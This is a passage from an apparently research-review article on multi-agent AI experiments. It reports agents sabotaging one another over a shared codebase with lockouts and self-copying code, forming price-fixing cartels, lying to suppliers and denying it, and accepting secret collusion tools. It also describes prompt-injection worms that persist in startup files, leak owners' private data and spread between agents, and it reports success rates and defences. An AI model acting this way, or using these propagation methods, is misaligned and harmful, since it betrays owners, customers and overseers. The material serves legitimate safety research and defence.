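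Another explanation is that agents can't check who is speaking or where a claim came from. Yang and colleagues note that a summary or handoff can drop the origin of a message even when each exchange is valid by itself. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) make a similar point about tools in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. If one agent prepares the details of an action and another carries it out, the second may lack the information to spot a mistake. Their paper catalogues threats rather than testing them, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

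Identity checks alone would have done little in the experiments above. The peer that passed on the malware command was a real member of the team, and the lying scout and the player who invented a rule were also who they appeared to be. In the malware case, as with the reader agent and the stranger's email, the important fact was where the message had originated.

Agents may also mistake a fluent explanation for knowledge. In one of the group discussions run by Abedini and colleagues, agents had to choose a tool for a user who wanted to send a text message. An honest agent initially gave "SMS_v2" a 70% probability of being the right tool. The attacker argued that "SMS_v2" was a decoy and that, under an internal naming scheme, the right tool was "petFood". The whole group came to agree. The argument was coherent, and the agents couldn't look up the naming scheme. But the attacker also kept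 repeating its answer, so we can't tell from this example how much the explanation persuaded the group and how much the repetition did.

Huang and colleagues suggest that odd stories can succeed where ordinary pressure fails because training data contain many examples of common sales tactics but few of imaginary treaties about coffee. Such stories are rare in the data because they rarely fool people, and a helpful model with no learned response goes along with them. This hypothesis fits both Microsoft results, in which stronger models handled the usual tricks well but still had occasional losses on unusual ones.

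The scout test gives some reason to think that the models matter more than missing identity checks, because newer models did better even though every listener had the same information about its sources. The newer models may have been more willing to doubt a source, or better at keeping track of contradictions. Anthropic favours the first explanation, at least for the remaining failures. It concludes that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but was not disposed to act on this without prompting.

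### When the lone dissenter is right

Making agents more suspicious would help protect them against a lying scout but, like stubbornness in the invoice example, it would also make them less likely to believe a lone agent that is right. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats for a buyer. All of them know that the first flat is cheaper and closer to the station, but only one knows that its roof is about to fail. For the group to choose well, that agent has to mention the roof, and the others have to let it change their minds.

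Anthropic ran tests of this kind, known as hidden-profile tasks, on groups of four agents, with 400 trials per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the difficulty lay in pooling the information. The scores don't separate cases where the agent with the decisive fact failed to press it from cases where the others ignored it, and only the latter would be misplaced distrust.

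Copies of one model may also agree without persuading each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a dissenter is wrong. When Anthropic started 30 copies of the same model at once on a programming project, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code.

Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can fix both errors. If agents ignored whoever disagreed with the majority, they would reject the lying scout's report but also ignore the agent that knew about the roof. An agent could tell the two cases apart, because the scout contradicts other reports about the same road, while the agent that knew about the roof adds a fact that nobody else has reported. It should compare the sources in the first case and check the new fact in the second.

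How suspicious an agent should be also depends on how common deception is. One of the four scouts was a liar, but most messages in an owner's inbox may be honest. Suppose one message in 1,000 is deceptive, and an agent flags 90% of deceptive messages and 5% of honest ones. It would flag about 51 of every 1,000 messages, and only about one of those would be deceptive.

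## Experiments in which agents share a workplace or a market

The lying scout and the dishonest sellers had instructions to deceive. Agents can also harm each other, or people outside the group, even when nobody has planted an attacker among them. In some experiments, agents fought over a task that they couldn't all complete. In others, they cooperated with each other at their customers' expense.

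### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic designed one of these experiments after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It asked three copies of the same Claude model to translate a Python program, one into Rust, one into TypeScript and one into Go. Each copy had its own machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. Nobody told the agents about each other. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

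If the Rust agent finds that TypeScript has replaced the version it installed a few minutes earlier, a colleague may have a different assignment, or someone may be attacking the system. Whichever model they ran on, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The interference was real, but they were wrong about the reason for it. They trusted each other too little, which is the opposite of the mistake an agent makes when it believes a lying scout. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some of the code they left behind copied itself, and Anthropic calls it malware.

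Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict continued until time ran out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

The 98% figure counts only how runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before the conflict ended in a truce. Even a temporary lockout is a security failure. Anthropic concluded that more capable models were not always better at getting along and could take forceful action sooner.

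The agents reached truces after they realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left apologies in shared files, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over whose version of the program performed best. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the codebase, abandoning their users' instructions. So even when agents reach a truce, the outcome may not be what their users want.

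### Sharing the work

Agents with compatible instructions worked together better. In the same study, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. Anderson cites this comparison of coordinated and separate agents.

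The separate agents had to search the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Excluding those, the group found roughly 4.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the separate agents. Anthropic calls the two rates comparable, and the difference is hard to interpret because one of the rates is based on only 21 flaws. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a code owner might find more by using both than by choosing one.

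If one of these agents missed a flaw, the mistake did not affect the others' work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, which required them to combine their work. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the code with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but incorporated few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents incorporated most of their changes, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and combined their changes successfully. Assigning roles to the agents or appointing one as chief executive made little difference.

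Agents can also interfere with each other when they share equipment. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one in 20,000.

Anthropic attributes the overload partly to the agents' similarity, which would make it a correlated failure. But asking more often can also benefit an agent surrounded by quite different agents. A run with a mixture of models would help show how much of the overload came from similarity. The agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They all chose the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same time and lowered everyone's score. Anthropic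 expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and often different models.

### Fixing prices

Anthropic also tested agents in a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Each seller paid a wholesale price of 10. When the others charge well above 10, a seller can take all the customers by charging slightly less than they do, so competition should push the price down to about 10. The sellers can avoid this by agreeing not to undercut each other.

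Suppose n sellers agree on a price p and share the customers equally. Each earns (p − 10)/n per customer, while a seller that undercuts the rest earns almost p − 10 until they respond. If they respond by cutting the price to 10 for good, keeping the agreement pays when

(p − 10)/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ p − 10, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Here δ is how much a seller values profit in the next round compared with profit now. For sellers to keep prices up, δ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and at least 0.875 with eight, so in theory a larger group should find this harder to do.

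Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price. To tell which happened here, we would need to know how far the price stayed above 10, which Anthropic doesn't report. The messages in the private channel are much clearer evidence of collusion.

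A cartel harms customers, but each agent in it may be serving its owner faithfully. An owner who checks only for disloyalty or lost money would therefore have no reason to intervene.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has studied competition over much longer periods. In its Vending-Bench 2, according to TechFeed, an agent starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored only on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

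GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a July 2026 round. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a cartel in which nobody would sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. The agents were buying them at $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If three sellers split the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about $0.22 per customer, averaged across all customers. A seller that takes every customer at $2.14 earns $0.64 per customer until the others respond.

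Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Customers may benefit when a cartel breaks down, so this count measures the agents' unreliability towards each other rather than harm to the public. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices.

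Anthropic has linked some of this behaviour to training. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on that model, quotes the company's explanation that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently made it less honest. Anthropic therefore left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the lies, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds then disappeared.

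Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. In one run it joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It was also easier to defraud, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. Training an agent to resist dishonest peers may therefore make it more dishonest, and removing that training may make it more gullible. But the two models could differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

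Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, partly returned to the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collusion. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that explains only part of the difference. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Despite its misconduct, it finished behind both competitors.

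Testing a model on its own may miss such behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit. The card's multi-agent tests, listed under capabilities, cover tasks such as searching the web as a team, so they don't show an owner how the model treats competitors.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

In the Arena, agents had to think of a cartel themselves or be invited into one by a rival. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept a ready-made means of colluding. Four agents played a game, and one was offered either a private channel to a partner or strategic hints for the pair. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool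 worked only if the partner accepted too.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. Private channels aren't wrong in themselves, and colleagues use them all the time, but someone who wants an agent to collude may only have to avoid describing the tools as unfair.

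Zeng and Rudzicz also offered tools available to every player on equal terms. The ten models that had accepted the unfair tools took the fair tools 95–100% of the time. These models may accept almost any tool, so the 98% figure is weak evidence that they prefer to cheat, but better evidence that a warning about unfairness does not stop them. Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too, so its earlier refusals may not have been about fairness. Only Qwen2.5-72B consistently took the fair tools and refused those openly described as unfair.

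GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but it formed an alliance in only 30% of cases when offered the channel and 3% when offered the hints. In the cases with hints, it invited Sonnet 4.5 97% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 always declined. The researchers measured the effects on play only with four small open-weight models. When these models formed alliances, the members coordinated against the other players and held a lasting lead in points.

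### Harm to people outside the group

A team can also treat outsiders worse than one of its members would. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten were consulting jobs based on real enforcement cases, and two were software projects. In every task, the most profitable action conflicted with an ethical goal. Teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all 12 tasks.

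In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

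This study compares teams of agents with single agents, which many multi-agent tests don't do. The researchers could also see some of what went wrong in the teams. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, finished their part without considering the whole plan. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. In the consulting tasks, the gap between teams and single agents was much smaller when the teams ran on Opus 4.5, so a more careful model may prevent much of the harm.

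Emergence AI ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported in September that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. A group's success alone doesn't prove that its members needed to work together. Emergence also has a commercial interest in how businesses see these risks, because it sells agent systems to them.

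The company had earlier left ten agents in each of five simulated worlds for just over two weeks, according to Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026). Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) reports that Claude agents committed no simulated crimes among themselves but became coercive when they shared a world with other models. But agents in the same world react to each other, so a single early theft could change how all ten behave. With only five worlds, chance could account for much of the difference.

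### How much the set-up forced the result

In the codebase experiment, the instructions guaranteed that at least two agents would fail, but they did not require sabotage, because an agent could have stopped and asked what to do. Anthropic reports no runs in which the agents knew about each other from the start or had a dependable way to reach their users, so we don't know how much either change would have helped.

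Telling the agents about each other would probably have prevented some of the fighting, since truces followed once they understood each other's goals. But it might not have been enough, because one Mythos Preview agent recognised that locking out the others could harm "real colleagues" and still considered doing so to end the conflict. The agents that made peace often asked for a human, which suggests that they would have used a channel to their owners. For that to work, someone would have to answer quickly and have the authority to choose one language for everyone, and the agents would have to stop changing the program while they waited.

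Cartels formed in the Arena even though the agents could report unfair behaviour to the management and knew that their competitors were AI agents. Opus 4.8 noticed the reporting tool and wondered whether a rival might report it for collusion, then colluded anyway. In another case it declined to collude because that was "probably against the rules". A reporting channel may therefore deter some agents if they expect a penalty. But agents have little reason to report a cartel that they all profit from, and the customers who pay for it don't see the agents' emails.

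The Arena also puts heavy pressure on agents to make money. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effect of a milder pressure, an instruction to maximise survival and points, by removing it. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the private channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The pressure to win therefore explains some of the collusion by these two models, but removing the instruction didn't change the answers of any of the eight open-weight models tested separately.

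Some agents also knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The review of the Opus 4.8 system card compares lying to an Arena supplier with lying in Diplomacy, a board game in which players expect to deceive each other. The Arena's cartel rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would collude in a real shop. Still, GPT-5.5 played under the same conditions as Fable 5 and never accepted an invitation to collude, so the game did not require collusion.

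Owners may find it hard to prevent both conflict and collusion, a tension that Anderson also describes. Agents that can talk to each other may settle a dispute over a codebase, but they can use the same channel to fix prices. A forum that owners can read would make an agreement harder to hide, although Anthropic's sellers matched their prices using only a public list.

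## Tests of whether harmful instructions spread between agents

A channel between agents can carry instructions as well as price agreements. Suppose the stranger's email asks the reader agent to send some of its owner's private files to an outside address, then pass the same request to every agent it knows. If the reader agent only sends the files, the leak is limited to one owner. If it also passes on the request, agents that the stranger had no way to contact will receive it from a teammate.

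Since 2024, researchers have tested whether harmful instructions spread between agents, and their results seem to conflict. In an experiment on OpenClaw agents, first published in March 2026, the receiving agent began passing the instruction on in 63% of trials. In August, another group reported that a one-paragraph warning stopped such messages completely.

### How an instruction travels from agent to agent

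To spread an instruction, an agent must read it in a message, web page or file, comply with it, and reproduce the text where another agent will read it, such as in a reply, forum post or shared document. An agent that would keep doing this is a carrier. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on AI trading systems, compares such "agent worms" with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that crossed the early internet within hours by exploiting software errors and weak passwords. Instructions can spread between agents without such weaknesses, because the agents copy them with the messaging tools their owners gave them.

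Suppose each agent carrying a harmful instruction contacts k new agents, and each of those becomes a carrier with probability p. Each carrier then produces kp new carriers on average. If k = 3 and p = 0.5, one initial carrier leads to 1.5 new carriers in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth. If p is 0.3 instead, each round adds fewer carriers than the last and the spread dies out. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind Viruses* that the spread keeps growing only if k is greater than 1/p.

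This arithmetic assumes that carriers keep meeting agents that haven't seen the instruction, which depends on the shape of the network. If each agent talks only to the next one in a line, the instruction gets through five of them with probability p⁵, or about 3% when p is 0.5. In a star network, the agent at the centre can pass it to every other agent in one step. The stubborn outlier was also more persuasive in that position.

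Shared memory also lets a harmful instruction spread more directly. Once an agent writes the instruction into a shared document, everyone who opens the document reads the original wording, and no other agent has to pass it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found four published trading systems that write to long-lived memory without checking what goes in.

An agent can keep spreading a harmful instruction for weeks if it saves the instruction in one of its startup files. Chu found no benchmark in the survey that tests for attacks that build up across sessions in this way.

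### Demonstrations in 2024

In February 2024, Xiangming Gu and colleagues published Agent Smith, which simulated a single harmful image spreading through up to a million agents that could read images. If the number of carriers doubles each round, one carrier becomes more than a million after 20 rounds.

Morris II, by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, followed a month later. It simulated email assistants that look up old messages before replying. The attackers put a self-copying prompt in one email, and each assistant that retrieved it leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next. In October, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's Prompt Infection showed agents within one team passing a harmful prompt to each other.

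Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that much of the copying in these early attacks came from the system's design. Its memory stored incoming text and images unchanged, so the agents did not have to decide that the material was worth keeping. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adds that Morris II and Prompt Infection relied on attacks built by hand for particular applications and did not persist between sessions. It reports a newer attack that made three hops between different agent frameworks without human action.

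### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents were already running, each acting for a person. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They posted on a forum, sent each other private messages, arranged meetings, traded goods and sent money. By the time of the test, in April 2026 or earlier, they had weeks of conversation history.

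As protection, the platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited how often they could use their tools, and took some tools away from agents that other agents voted down.

In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message asking it to disclose its owner's private wallet data and forward the message to someone else. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed the data and chose the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. It used over 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for. Microsoft's original account gives six agents, whereas Huang and colleagues later wrote that the message passed through more than 100, which seems to be the size of the platform.

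Microsoft Research calls this failure propagation, and says testing agents in isolation could not reproduce it or the other failures. That is true of the loop, but the leak may be what Yang and colleagues call an inherited failure. If each agent would have handed over the data when tested alone, the network only made the leak spread further and cost more.

The second attack relied more on other agents in the network. The researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that started it. Some agents invented evidence against the accused, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The accusing agent's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation. Microsoft Research calls this amplification.

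Next, the researchers set up three accounts that backed up each other's claims about an invented audit. An agent that tried to check the story with a second source was therefore asking the same attacker again, a failure that Microsoft Research calls trust capture. Some agents refused, and one of them wrote that "a chorus is not a credential." But one agent named five accounts it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

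The last attack used an uninvolved agent as a go-between. The researchers asked it to find out about another agent's setup and report back. It wrote its own questions, which were friendlier and more detailed than the request. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker never contacted the target directly, and the go-between's owner didn't know the agent was collecting information. Microsoft Research calls this failure "invisibility" because no single agent could see the whole path. Elsewhere on the platform, agents forwarded fake security alerts to their owners, so the attack also reached people the researchers had never contacted.

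A few agents became more careful without being told to. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions only told it in general terms to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the warnings gained influence through the same forum and votes as the false accusation, so trusting popular posts makes agents safer only when those posts are accurate.

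Microsoft Research doesn't report how many times it tried each attack or how often agents refused before and after the manifesto. The test therefore shows that these failures can happen on a busy platform, but provides little evidence of how common they would be.

### Spread between OpenClaw agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a harmful instruction spread from one agent to another. They ran unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network and gave the instruction to one agent, which then tried to pass it to a second through a web page, a "skill" (an add-on package that extends what an agent can do) or a direct message. The instruction told the receiving agent to collect details about its computer, waste computing resources or fetch further orders from the attacker. They tested five models and ran 50 trials of each combination of model, route and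 instruction, for a total of 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instruction in AGENTS.md, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and later passed the instruction on while answering an ordinary request. The first agent could try three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time.

| Model | Success at the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
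|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Repeated attempts raised the average rate across models from 46% to 63%, so a model that refuses once may still comply if the sender keeps asking. Harmful instructions succeeded most often when they came in skills, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Even Kimi-K2.5 failed 53% of the time when the instruction came in a skill. Skills are meant to tell agents what to do, so an agent has less reason to reject an instruction it finds in one.

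Zhang and colleagues ran 90 further trials, restarting agents five times in each after the agents had saved the instruction. None of the agents removed it.

The study also measured how far the instruction could travel, up to a maximum of five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Skills and web pages keep the instruction's exact wording, but each agent rewrites a direct message, and this weakened the instruction. For example, an order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a peer. The study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, was the most compliant of the five models, so chains on other models would probably be shorter.

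Zhang and colleagues then estimated what would happen among 40,000 agents, using a standard model of a disease that people can catch again after they recover. If owners clean up a share γ of the carriers in each round, the long-run share of agents that carry the instruction is

1 − ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1 + kp),

or zero if this is negative. With five contacts per round, p = 0.63 and γ = 0.05, the share is 96%. If owners clean up half of the carriers each round, it is 51%. If each agent also has only one contact per round, the instruction dies out.

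Under this formula, a partial defence may achieve little, because the instruction dies out only when kp is less than γ/(1 − γ). With five contacts and 5% clean-up, p must be below about 0.01. Cutting p from 0.63 to 0.30 would lower the long-run share only from 96% to 94%.

The weak point of this estimate is its definition of a contact. The measured p comes from conversations of up to 24 turns with a persistent sender, and the model assumes that every carrier has five such conversations per round and that all agents are vulnerable. It also assumes that owners who have cleaned up an agent do nothing to protect it from reinfection. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower because other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice the odd requests, and owners choose different settings.

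In tests by Zhang and colleagues, blocking unapproved commands stopped the harmful actions, but agents still saved the instruction and passed it on at nearly the usual rate. Running all of an agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the spread entirely, because the agent's changes to AGENTS.md never reached the real file. None of the 14 active deployments and 36 backups whose settings they found on GitHub used the sandbox. Owners may avoid it because it also discards changes they want the agent to keep.

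A version of the skill attack adapted to Hermes Agent, a separate framework from OpenClaw, succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw. Hermes's skill scanner caught the original attack every time but missed the adapted one.

### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether a message could spread just by persuading agents. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if the agents that adopt it then spread it. They used an automated search to find messages that spread well, so the rates they report are for strong attacks on the models the search targeted, mainly Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

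In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One of them carried the message from the start and could only write to the others. Another model then read each agent's memory notes and counted the agent as converted only if the notes clearly promoted the idea.

Harmless ideas spread widely. One team of Haiku 4.5 agents neglected its coding tasks to design software for translating whale calls. A message calling for AI to dominate humans persuaded agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but had no effect on those running on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Agents that adopted a harmful idea often discussed converting or excluding the rest, but they went as far as probing their cloud server in only one of 20 trials with Gemini.

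Here too, the shape of the network affected how many agents adopted the idea. Far fewer did when the first carrier could write to only one teammate, who could then write to the others.

The second experiment tested longer chains. A carrier and a fresh agent talked for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the conversation, so the message could remain only in the new agent's files. Four of the messages asked for actions, ranging from leaving a cryptocurrency advert in a text file to deleting a user's files.

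Of the new carriers, 88% saved the message in SOUL.md, which loads into the prompt at every start, and these converted the next agent 55% of the time. Carriers that saved it in another file succeeded only 17% of the time, and they usually failed because they never mentioned the message after starting up. Overall, a carrier converted the next agent about half the time (p ≈ 0.5), so it would need to meet more than two new agents for the number of carriers to keep growing.

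Haiku 4.5 rejected every openly harmful ideology, but messages that presented a harmful action as useful could get it to delete files. Its refusals seem to have depended more on a message's stated purpose than on the action it requested.

Ideas also changed as agents retold them. One about American dominance ended up as a reminder that agents depend on Linux. The message kept spreading but no longer did what its designers intended.

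The messages often failed outside the conditions the search had selected them for. Two of the ideologies that had spread in the coding team converted no agents once the agents had OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. Sonnet 4.6 refused the action messages even when the text was already in its instructions, and warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly resisted. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, so more capable models aren't always safer.

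Agents with no task or settled identity were the easiest to convert. Agents carrying the message were often distracted by coding work and didn't pass it on. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted the messages less.

The biggest effect came from a paragraph in SOUL.md that told agents to be wary of requests to do something and pass it on. With this warning, none of the four action messages spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 messages in search of one that could get around the warning, but none got past the first new agent. They ran this harder test only on Haiku 4.5. In some conversations, the agent with the warning persuaded the carrier to delete the message.

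Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, where messages had to spread through public posts. Some posts converted the first agent that read them, but that agent's own posts mixed the message with everything else on the site, and no other agent picked it up. A message could spread through posts only when ordinary malware copied it by overwriting the agent's files. The researchers also found no clear case of agent-to-agent spread in posts on the real Moltbook up to 18 March 2026, although people had attempted it.

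### Why spread looks easy in some tests and weak in others

| Test | How the agents met | What kept the instruction alive | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | Private messages on a busy platform | Constant forwarding | All six agents in the group |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long conversations on a quiet test network | AGENTS.md | 63% of trials |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, pairs | Ten turns each, usually with no other work | SOUL.md | About half of meetings |
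| Papadopoulos and colleagues, mock social network | Public posts among many others | SOUL.md | No further than the first new agent, without malware |

The two studies had similar success rates under similar conditions. Zhang and colleagues' direct message took hold in 55% of trials, and Papadopoulos and colleagues converted about half of the agents in their pairs. Both groups tested agents that had little else to do and could edit the files that govern their own behaviour. Their conclusions differ largely because Papadopoulos and colleagues then changed those conditions.

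Part of the remaining difference in results comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues tested no Claude, Gemini or GPT models, and Microsoft's list includes no Claude models. DeepSeek V3.2, which both of the other groups tested, gave in 78% of the time in one study and adopted the idea of AI dominance in the other. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and the results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differ so sharply that it is risky to guess how current models would do.

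Permission to edit startup files matters at least as much. Removing it stopped the spread entirely in one study, and saving the message in a less prominent file cut its success by more than two thirds in the other. But an instruction can do damage without lasting long. Microsoft's relayed message could spread without surviving a restart, because every agent could find another recipient within minutes.

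The effect of realism is less clear. Results from the mock social network suggest that busy, public settings weaken these messages. Microsoft's platform was also busy, and its agents had weeks of history, yet the relay reached every agent in the test group. But that message arrived privately and asked for something the agent could do at once. A post in a feed has to stand out from the others and then stay intact when agents retell it. A direct message may therefore be much more dangerous than a public post, even between the same two agents.

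The studies disagree most about warnings. Zhang and colleagues tested three written warnings, the strongest of which told agents never to change their own files because a message, web page or skill asked them to. It lowered the attacks' success rate on four models from 65% to 37%, in 60 trials. The warning used by Papadopoulos and colleagues described the request to pass something on, which every successful message in their study had to contain. The pressure on agents was also weaker in their study, since the carriers had ten turns and no skills to offer. In the OpenClaw tests, the protective rule and the harmful instruction often ended up in the same file, and the model tended to follow whichever gave more concrete steps. Testing Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning in Zhang and colleagues' set-up would show whether its wording or the easier conditions explained the difference in results.

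An attacker may not need instructions to spread between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that when a team of agents shares one computer, controlling a single agent is enough to reach the machine, and that on an open network it is simpler to flood the site with posts. Spread is most useful when the attacker can reach a valuable agent only through other agents, as with the main agent and the reader agent. The closest test of that arrangement used a coding team in which the first agent to carry the message could write to only one teammate. The message usually stopped at that teammate, but in some trials it reached the rest of the team.

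## A two-week live test of agents with email and chat accounts

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers write to six OpenClaw agents by email and on the chat service Discord over two weeks in February 2026. The participants improvised their messages, whereas most of the experiments on spreading instructions used messages that researchers had written and refined in advance. The organisers encouraged participants to break the agents in any way they could think of. Some participants asked for small favours, and others lied about who they were.

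Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures exist, not to measure how often they occur. One leaked mailbox is enough to prove that an agent can leak its owner's mail, but proving that an agent is safe would take many tests. They therefore report sixteen cases and no success rates. On their project page, they count ten of these as vulnerabilities and six as safe behaviour.

### Six agents and their owners

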